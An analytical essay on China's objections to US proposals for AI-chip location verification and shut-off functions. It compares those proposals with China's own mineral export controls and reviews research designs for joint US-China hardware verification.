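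In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, it said that companies outside the United States that rent out computing power would have to use the software to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as a check on the identity and location of the chips' users.

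If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, a tool that identifies users can reveal who the company is, but a tool that locates chips reveals only that the data centre still has them. Faisal adds that the software can track chips for US government audits.

### Four objections

Chinese officials have given several reasons for opposing these functions, though not always separately. The first two come from the H20 dispute. The others come from statements about American chip policy generally, and apply to tracking because tracking would enforce that policy.

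On 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers "could remotely control the devices via specific signals". The warning covered foreign chips, smart devices and software in general. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, said that a hardware backdoor in the H20 could allow remote shutdown.

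If these chips had a shut-off function, a Chinese bank or hospital that ran its AI systems on them could lose those systems in a dispute between governments, even if it had broken no rules. The objection would mostly disappear if the chips could only report their location, but Chinese buyers would need a way to confirm that. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say that someone could insert malicious code during manufacturing, packaging or testing, and that buyers would struggle to detect it. Nvidia also writes the chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs them, so it could add functions in a later update.

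Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, raised a related concern when he told Asia Times that any system for tracking chips would immediately become a cybersecurity vulnerability. The U.S. Senate bill would also require officials to examine whether further mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities. An agreement between China and the United States would not remove this problem, because a shut-off command that both governments had approved could still be stolen.

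The State Security Ministry warned that manufacturers could command a device "to collect specified data and send it back". The Cyberspace Administration of China cited the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law when it summoned Nvidia, but it did not identify any data that the H20 chip had leaked.

A timed signal shows a server which chip replied, when it replied and roughly how far away it is, but very little about what the chip is doing. The server does not need access to a company's AI model or its customers' records. Reporting only location would therefore answer most of this objection, but not all of it. Thousands of replies could together show how many advanced chips China has and which regions they are in, and the American record of users would add names. China would have reason to treat that information as sensitive even if each reply were harmless. Software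 that also monitors performance, as Fleet Intelligence does, reveals more.

**Discrimination against China.** In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded to the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill. Liu told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and to stop politicising and weaponising trade and technology, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Liu was objecting to all three measures and did not mention tracking in the remarks Chow quotes.

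The Chip Security Act would require the same mechanism in chips sent to Germany as in those sent to Malaysia, but the licensing rules that the mechanism would enforce discriminate between foreign buyers. Washington would be much less concerned about a chip that turned up in France instead of Germany than about one that turned up in Shenzhen. Limiting the chip to reporting its location would not answer the objection about discrimination, because the United States needs to know where chips are to enforce different rules for China.

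**Extraterritorial reach.** Chinese officials have objected to the extraterritorial reach of US controls, but none seems to have made this argument specifically about location verification. The clearest objection came in May 2025, when MOFCOM said that "Washington's hand has stretched too far" after the US Commerce Department warned companies anywhere in the world against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. China's foreign ministry made a similar complaint about the remote-access rule of November 2026.

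This objection would be easy to make because the bill covers transfers within a foreign country. If one Malaysian company sold a chip to another, the American requirement would still apply, even long after the chip was exported. The objection would also apply to a system that only tracked location, and might be stronger, because such a system would be most useful in third countries. If Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best chips, most of the chips the system tracked would be in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

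Nvidia's market in China has shrunk since the H20 dispute. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling China the H200, the H20's more powerful successor, and tells investors to expect no revenue from the country, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Location verification would now threaten Chinese companies mainly by exposing smuggled chips, and Huang acknowledged to senators that such chips are reaching China. This is awkward for Beijing, because defending smuggling is much harder than objecting to the control of chips that Chinese companies bought legally.

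### Did the objection protect Chinese chipmakers?

The timing suggests that security was not Beijing's only concern. The CAC summoned Nvidia two days after Reuters reported that the company had ordered 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, said that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power, but that Chinese companies still used the H20 for its higher bandwidth and Nvidia's software. Making those companies nervous about the H20 would therefore help Huawei.

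American officials had also given Beijing a commercial reason to discourage purchases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly described the H20 as an inferior chip and said selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China, according to Geopolitechs. In August John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed allowing sales only of chips slightly better than China's own, to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American hardware. Beijing could reasonably infer from these statements that limiting purchases would help Chinese chipmakers.

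Cui Fan comes close to saying this. He observes that between July and August the government lost hope that Washington would relax its controls, and turned to chip security and protecting Chinese chipmakers from American rivals. Cui presents this as his own observation, not official policy, but he advises MOFCOM and was defending China's position, so he had little reason to invent a protectionist motive.

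China's guidance on chip purchases also suggests a security motive, though less clearly. The State Security Ministry suggested only that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips and operating systems. By November 2025, according to Reuters, officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and those in the early stages of construction to remove foreign ones. That instruction covers far more than secret work, but it would still make sense as a security measure if officials feared that Congress could force any American chipmaker to add tracking, as the Chip Security Act proposed.

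The September guidance on the RTX Pro 6000D is stronger evidence of protectionism. The Financial Times reported that it followed discussions in which regulators concluded that Chinese AI chips had become as good as the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. That comparison helps show whether Chinese companies can manage without American chips, but not whether those chips contain backdoors.

Protecting China's chip industry probably explains the scale and timing of the campaign better than it explains the objection itself. The CAC could cite an actual American bill and White House plan, and even a government with no chip industry to protect might refuse chips that a rival could track or disable. But if Beijing also wants customers for Huawei, it has less reason to accept a technical fix, and Nvidia might not win back the Chinese market even if it proved that its chips had no shut-off function.

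### Chinese views on shared verification

Searches found no Chinese official who has said that China would accept hardware-based controls under shared rules, and no Chinese scholar who has proposed such an arrangement to settle the dispute over American chips. Such proposals may exist in Chinese journals or private talks. Chinese officials have also had little reason to address the idea in public, because under the Chip Security Act American officials would set the requirements and keep the records, and China would have no role in running the system.

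The nearest thing to Chinese acceptance of such functions came in September 2024, before the H20 dispute, at a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Participants signed a statement calling for methods that would let states verify one another's claims about AI safety. It lists hardware mechanisms on AI chips as a possible method, along with audits and software records, and calls for international collaboration to develop and test them. The Chinese signatories included the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

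Yao and Zhang were not speaking for the government, and hardware is only one example in a longer list. The Venice statement they endorsed describes tools that states would use to check compliance with commitments they had all made, whereas the Chip Security Act would help one state enforce its own export controls. A Chinese scientist could consistently support the statement and oppose the bill.

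## Is China's objection consistent with its own controls?

China objects to foreign governments tracking or disabling AI chips, while its own officials decide which foreign factories may buy its metals. The table lists China's main export controls since 2023 for comparison with hardware-based controls.

| Control | Trigger | Target | Reach abroad | Information demanded | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
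| Gallium, germanium and graphite licences, 2023 | Probably American chip controls | All countries | Buyers' promises on use and resale | End user, end use, contract | No |
| Near-ban on gallium and germanium, December 2024 | American chipmaking controls | United States | Resale from other countries | Stricter checks on graphite users | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | American tariffs | All countries | Buyers' promises on use and resale | End user, end use, company profile, often photographs | No |
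| Nexperia chip ban, October 2025 | Dutch intervention | Buyers of chips packaged in China | None | Civilian use, for an exemption | Partly |
| Notice 61, October 2025 | American 50% ownership rule | All countries | Foreign-made goods and resale | Chinese rare-earth share, declared to each buyer | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Dual-use ban, January 2026 | Remark about Taiwan | Japan | Resale from other countries | Risk assessment and written promise for watch-listed buyers | No |

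The charge of inconsistency rests on three premises:

1. China calls supply-chain leverage illegitimate.
2. China uses supply-chain leverage itself.
3. Hardware-based controls are leverage of the same kind.

If all three are true, China has no principled reason to reject hardware-based controls, but it could still have a good practical one. A shut-off command that hackers could steal is dangerous whether or not China's position is consistent. Nvidia also opposes shut-off functions, and it has no mineral export controls that would make its objection inconsistent, though it does have commercial reasons to object. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company's security chief compared them to the Clipper Chip, a failed American scheme of the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted communications.

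### What China condemns

Chinese officials usually object to the "abuse" of export controls. In June 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson accused Washington of abusing them in the name of national security and urged it to stop discriminating against China, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). Xinhua reported that in November a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security". Neither said that a government has no right to license its exports, so the first premise is false as a claim about export controls in general.

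But Chinese officials also use much broader language. In the 2020 speech on dependence as a deterrent, Xi called for international rules that would keep "non-economic factors" out of supply chains. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Chow, the Chinese embassy told Washington to respect "the law of the market economy and free trade rules". Taken literally, these statements would rule out most of China's own licensing, because refusing a licence on security grounds puts a non-economic factor into a supply chain.

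Even the narrower standard is awkward for China. Cui Fan, who advises MOFCOM, argues in the essay translated by Geopolitechs that China's controls are in principle non-discriminatory because they don't target any particular country. But the same essay quotes the December 2024 notice, which names the United States. Cui can defend that notice as a reply to American discrimination. The ban on Japan, which MOFCOM imposed a few months after he wrote, is much harder to defend this way because the first reason MOFCOM gave for it was a political remark.

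A weaker version of the premise is therefore true. China condemns discriminatory or politically motivated controls, but it has imposed at least one that is both.

### Which uses were replies

A government that accepts retaliation as legitimate can use its own leverage to retaliate without contradicting itself. Cui's chronology of September 2025 is good evidence that China was retaliating. On 12 September the United States added 23 Chinese companies to its Entity List. The next day China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips and an inquiry into discrimination against its chip industry. The United States listed 11 more entities on 16 September, and MOFCOM penalised six American ones on 25 September. The United States then issued its 50% ownership rule on 29 September and listed more entities on 8 October. MOFCOM issued Notice 61 on 9 October.

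In any such chronology, which side appears to be retaliating depends on the starting date. Cui starts with the American tariffs of 2 April 2025. An American official could start two days later, when MOFCOM restricted rare earths, and present the May restrictions on chip design software as the response. China was the first to withhold goods in that round. Cui could then cite the American chip controls of 2022, and the official could cite the disruption of rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010.

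Cui also points to the scale of US controls, citing a BIS review showing that the United States refused licences for $545 billion of exports to China between 2018 and 2023, or about $90 billion a year. That figure probably overstates the lost trade, since companies can apply for more than they ship and can reapply after a refusal. It still supports his point that the United States has used export controls far more than China has, but it does not show that any particular Chinese control was a response to US controls.

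The controls that applied to every country are harder to defend as replies. They also affected German companies that needed Chinese magnets in April 2025, although those companies had no role in setting tariffs. MOFCOM itself presented the controls as ordinary security measures.

The second premise is true, and retaliation excuses only part of the conduct that makes it true. Retaliation best excuses the near-ban on gallium, which was aimed at the country that had restricted chipmaking, but it doesn't excuse the ban on exports to Japan.

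### Refusing a sale and controlling a machine

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a Chinese cloud company runs 20,000 American chips and retires 4,000 of them each year. If Washington stops all sales, the company still has 16,000 working chips after a year and 12,000 after two, which gives it time to buy Huawei's chips and adapt its software. If the chips need a new permit every month, Washington could disable all of them within a month by withholding the permits, or within minutes if it could send a shut-off command.

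This comparison makes China's controls look slightly milder than they are, because factories use up magnets faster than chips wear out. A car factory with three weeks' stock of magnets has to stop production three weeks after MOFCOM holds up its supplier's licence. For the factory, that is closer to a shut-off than to a refused chip sale, although cars already on the road keep running.

China claims some authority over goods it has already sold. The resale provision in MOFCOM's Notice 61 made no exception for goods bought earlier. A Dutch trader with Chinese terbium in a warehouse would have needed permission to export it to Switzerland. But the trader could still have used the terbium in the Netherlands, and nothing in the metal would have prevented an unlicensed shipment.

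Notice 61 also required companies to pass a declaration from buyer to buyer, which makes it the closest Chinese counterpart to chip tracking.

| | Notice 61 declaration | Location verification | Shut-off function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone learns | The product and its share of Chinese rare earths | Which chip replied and roughly where it is | Nothing, unless the chip also reports data |
| Who learns it | The next buyer, and MOFCOM when someone applies for a licence | Whoever runs the server, and any government it reports to | Depends on the design |
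| When they learn it | At each sale or export | Whenever the server sends a query | Depends on the design |
| Who can stop use | Nobody, though MOFCOM can refuse exports and future supplies | Nobody, without a separate function | Whoever sends the command or issues the permits |
| When they can stop it | Before the next shipment | Not applicable | At any time, or when a permit expires |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the American AI policy institute IAPS, distinguishes between verifying a chip's location, its user and its use. A timed signal shows only the location, whereas China's rare-earth applications also require information about the user and the use.

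Chip tracking is more intrusive in other ways. A magnet buyer knows what it is disclosing and can decide whether the magnets are worth the disclosure, whereas a chip's owner decides once, at purchase, and the server can then check the chip for years. The owner can lie on a declaration, but faking a signal's travel time is much harder. Beijing would also find it harder to learn what the other side knew, because the records would be on a foreign server.

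American legislation has so far focused mostly on gathering information about chips rather than controlling their use. The U.S. House amendment offered in June 2026 states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing that would stop a chip from working outside a set area. This is weaker than a prohibition because the amendment preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States.

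The bill's supporters see tracking as a way to restrict supply. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, John Moolenaar praises the bill for using location verification and "denying our adversaries access to computing power". China likewise collects information about magnet buyers to decide whom to supply.

So the third premise is roughly true of location verification but false of a shut-off function. The charge of inconsistency is fair when Chinese officials object to being tracked, but much weaker when they object that someone abroad could switch off their computers, because China's mineral controls give it no comparable power.

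### China objects to being the target

There are at least four explanations for China's position, and its past conduct fits more than one of them. They differ more clearly in how they predict China would respond to an arrangement that does not yet exist, in which every advanced AI chip in the United States and China, including Huawei's and Nvidia's, had the same verification hardware. Engineers from both countries could inspect the design, and both governments would see the results.

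China may have no objection to leverage except when it is used against China. Few analysts put it so bluntly, though Gewirtz's 2020 account of Beijing's aims came close.

The 50% ownership rules fit this explanation best. According to Cui, MOFCOM called the American rule "extremely malicious in nature" and adopted its own ten days later.

China's old rare-earth quotas are the hardest case to explain by self-interest alone. China dropped them after losing at the World Trade Organization. It was not acting purely on principle, because the winners could have retaliated if it had refused, but it did accept a common rule that limited its own leverage. Cui adds that Chinese scholars were already debating extraterritorial sanctions nearly thirty years ago, after the American Helms-Burton and D'Amato acts. Those laws were aimed at trade and investment with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The scholars worried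 about Chinese companies too, but China was not the main target.

If this explanation is right, Beijing would try to make the joint scheme restrict the United States more than China. It would welcome checks on American data centres, seek exemptions for its own and lose interest if the terms had to be equal.

### China demands reciprocity

Cui argues that China is claiming powers the United States already uses. He cites Paul Triolo, an American technology analyst whose chart matches China's October 2025 measures to earlier American ones. By Cui's account, the American foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and the 25% de minimis threshold from 1987. On this view, China can accept extraterritorial rules as long as it has equivalent ones to respond with.

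The 2025 port fees are an almost perfect example, although they are not export controls. Washington gave 180 days' notice of fees on Chinese shipping. China introduced its own fees on 14 October, just as the American ones were about to start, and the two governments later suspended them together. Among the export controls, Notice 61 fits best, because China suspended it in return for the US suspending its 50% rule.

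The ban on Japan is the worst fit, because even Cui's flexible idea of reciprocity cannot turn a remark into an export control.

A government that wanted reciprocity would accept the joint scheme in principle and then argue about what counts as equal. A rule requiring every chip to report its location would apply equally to both countries, but the United States would still refuse to sell China its best chips. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says in The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025) that it is "hard to imagine" Beijing cooperating closely on AI governance while it faces American restrictions on hardware.

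China would therefore probably demand relief from chip controls in exchange. Cui's essay suggests that the two sides might first agree to add no new restrictions during the talks, then gradually remove existing ones, and finally promise not to bring them back. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 would have violated the first agreement.

### China objects to foreign control of installed equipment

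Chinese officials cited security as the reason for the H20 summons. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025) quotes Chinese experts who defend the summons on those grounds. One of them, Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, told China Daily that if the chips had backdoors, customers around the world might abandon them "over fears of remote shutdowns or data theft".

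Some American analysts also take the concern seriously. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* treats the H20 dispute as an early example of the backlash that built-in security features can provoke. It suggests that suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if buyers associate American chips with enforcement. If customers in friendly countries might react this way, China's objection can be explained without a motive specific to China.

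The H20 summons is the best fit because the Cyberspace Administration of China specifically mentioned tracking and remote shutdown. Its timing fits slightly less well, because it came almost three months after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Asia Times notes that the bill received little media attention then. But the White House had endorsed exploring location verification the week before the summons, which gave the regulator a new reason to act.

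Fear that foreigners could shut off chips in China may explain why Chinese officials object to shut-off functions, but it can't explain their objection to chip controls as a whole. The remote-access rule is the hardest to explain this way, because they condemned it as coercion although it gives nobody control over a machine in China.

On this explanation, China's response to the joint scheme would depend on what the hardware could do. Beijing could accept a device that only reported a chip's location, if Chinese engineers could confirm that it did nothing else. It would reject a shut-off function, even if the United States accepted the same one, unless every shut-off command needed China's consent to work.

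### China is bargaining and protecting its chipmakers

The remaining explanation is that the security complaint serves other purposes. Jost Wübbeke of the consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in *Nvidia says no 'backdoors' in chips as China questions security*, says that China wants to promote Huawei's 910C chip as an alternative to the H20. *Back to the Future*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, adds that the Trump administration approved H20 sales partly to limit Huawei's market. Cui's observation that Beijing changed its focus that summer also supports this explanation.

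The summons also came during trade negotiations. George Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that it came days after the Stockholm talks and two weeks after Washington approved H20 sales. The timing only suggests a link to the negotiations, because most Chinese trade decisions in 2025 came shortly before or after a round of talks.

The September 2025 guidance against Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D is the best evidence of protectionism, and the trade truce is the best evidence of bargaining.

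Chinese companies' use of foreign chips abroad does not fit well with the protectionist explanation. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at a Shanghai AI conference, finds that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on American Blackwell-class chips, which they reach through partners outside China. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind. If Beijing's priority were to protect Huawei, it would have reason to stop this, but it apparently hasn't. As for bargaining, China has never suspended its ban on exports to American military users in exchange for anything.

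Under this explanation, China's answer to the joint scheme would depend on what it was offered and on Huawei's progress. While Chinese companies still needed American chips, Beijing might agree to verification in return for access to them. Once Huawei caught up, Beijing would have less to gain and might resist putting extra hardware in Chinese chips. It would also want the option to suspend its participation, as it has suspended Notice 61. Such an option would suit a trade truce, but a verification scheme is of little use if either side can stop it every two months.

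### Proposals for joint verification

No government has offered China such a scheme. Researchers have published several designs, however, and these show what Beijing would have to accept.

China would probably find it easiest to accept hardware that observes but does not control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. The two sides would also create a data centre that both had verified and use it to run privacy-preserving computations. This should let each side check claims about the other's AI work without seeing its secrets. If China mainly fears foreign control of its equipment, it should find this much more acceptable than the Chip Security Act. If it still refused after inspecting the hardware, protectionism would become a more likely explanation.

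Other designs would restrict what a chip can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written for a British government research agency, describes a separate processor on the chip that would let others verify the chip's past and future behaviour. To guarantee future behaviour, the processor must be able to stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule. The owner would therefore give up some control, even though no foreign official would have to send a command.

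*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a stricter option called offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it has a valid licence. The paper suggests this partly for "less trusted actors", a phrase that Chinese officials could easily take as aimed at them. Sharing control of such a system would be difficult. If both governments had to sign every licence, each could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. If each government signed only for its own chips, neither could shut down the other's, but the licences would not restrain either government. A country seeking reciprocity might accept the first arrangement as mutual deterrence, but a country that objected to foreign control would not.

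Two broader plans would bind both countries. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises an American forecasting group's proposal for a joint regime that would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites. If the two countries had 10 million advanced chips in total, 150,000 would remain untracked, enough for a large data centre. Each government would have to trust that the other did not own most of the untracked chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the size of AI training runs and verifying the limits by tracking chips and checking their use. It acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

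Joint hardware would also take longer to build than one-sided tracking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing equipment, and two to five years to produce more secure chips and deploy them widely. If work began in January 2027, the added hardware would be ready between 2028 and 2030. The Chip Security Act could require some form of tracking by about the end of 2027. In that case, China would be judging a joint scheme after the United States had begun tracking chips on its own.

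Rehman wants the Commerce Department to be required to keep records of exported chips, because they could make a later treaty easier to verify. But the records would leave out chips that stayed in the United States, so a Chinese government that wanted reciprocity would demand an equivalent record of American data centres.

Some Chinese scholars support joint verification of AI, though not specifically of chips. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua, argues that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong compares it to Cold War arms control, in which inspections and satellite images let rivals check each other without relying on trust. Dong proposes tests of AI models and tamper-evident records of what they do, and complains that American safety terms have doubled as tools of industrial policy. This position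 roughly fits the reciprocity explanation, since Dong objects to standards that American institutions wrote for American products and welcomes ones that both sides design. But Dong does not speak for the government and does not discuss shut-off functions.

The United States might reject equal terms before China had to decide whether to accept them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US &amp; China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the United States needs to stay ahead of China for AI safety talks to work, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*.

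Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants an agreement that puts "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings doubts that the current talks can produce any mutual limits. If Beijing rejected a deal like McGuire's, it would be hard to tell whether it objected to verification or to the unequal terms.

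An analysis of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi from China's Fudan University is similarly cautious and forecasts a long dialogue about shared limits rather than an early breakthrough. Neither government is yet close to a proposal that would test the four predictions directly.

### What conduct cannot show about belief

China's controls are stronger evidence of what its government was willing to do than of what its leaders think is right. People often break principles they sincerely hold, especially when they believe the other side broke them first. A Chinese official could believe that weaponizing supply chains is wrong and still recommend it as the only way to make Washington stop.

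The Chinese government also consists of several institutions with different jobs. The cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia, the State Security Ministry warned about backdoors, and MOFCOM runs the mineral licences. The regulator may have been worried about shut-off functions, while trade officials may have seen a useful argument and industrial planners an opportunity for Huawei. The public record doesn't show whose view prevailed, or whether anyone had to choose between them.

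Nobody has offered China joint verification, so its failure to accept it is weak evidence of its position. The available evidence comes from disputes in which China had some reason to object under every explanation, so it does little to show which one is right.

China's future decisions about foreign chips and its own AI models would be more informative. If Chinese engineers inspected a foreign chip and confirmed that it could only report its location, but Beijing still kept it out, that would count against the security explanation. Asia Society notes public reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese AI models. If Beijing let foreign customers use those models only through servers in China, it could cut them off at any time, which is the kind of power over technology in use that it objects to in American chips.
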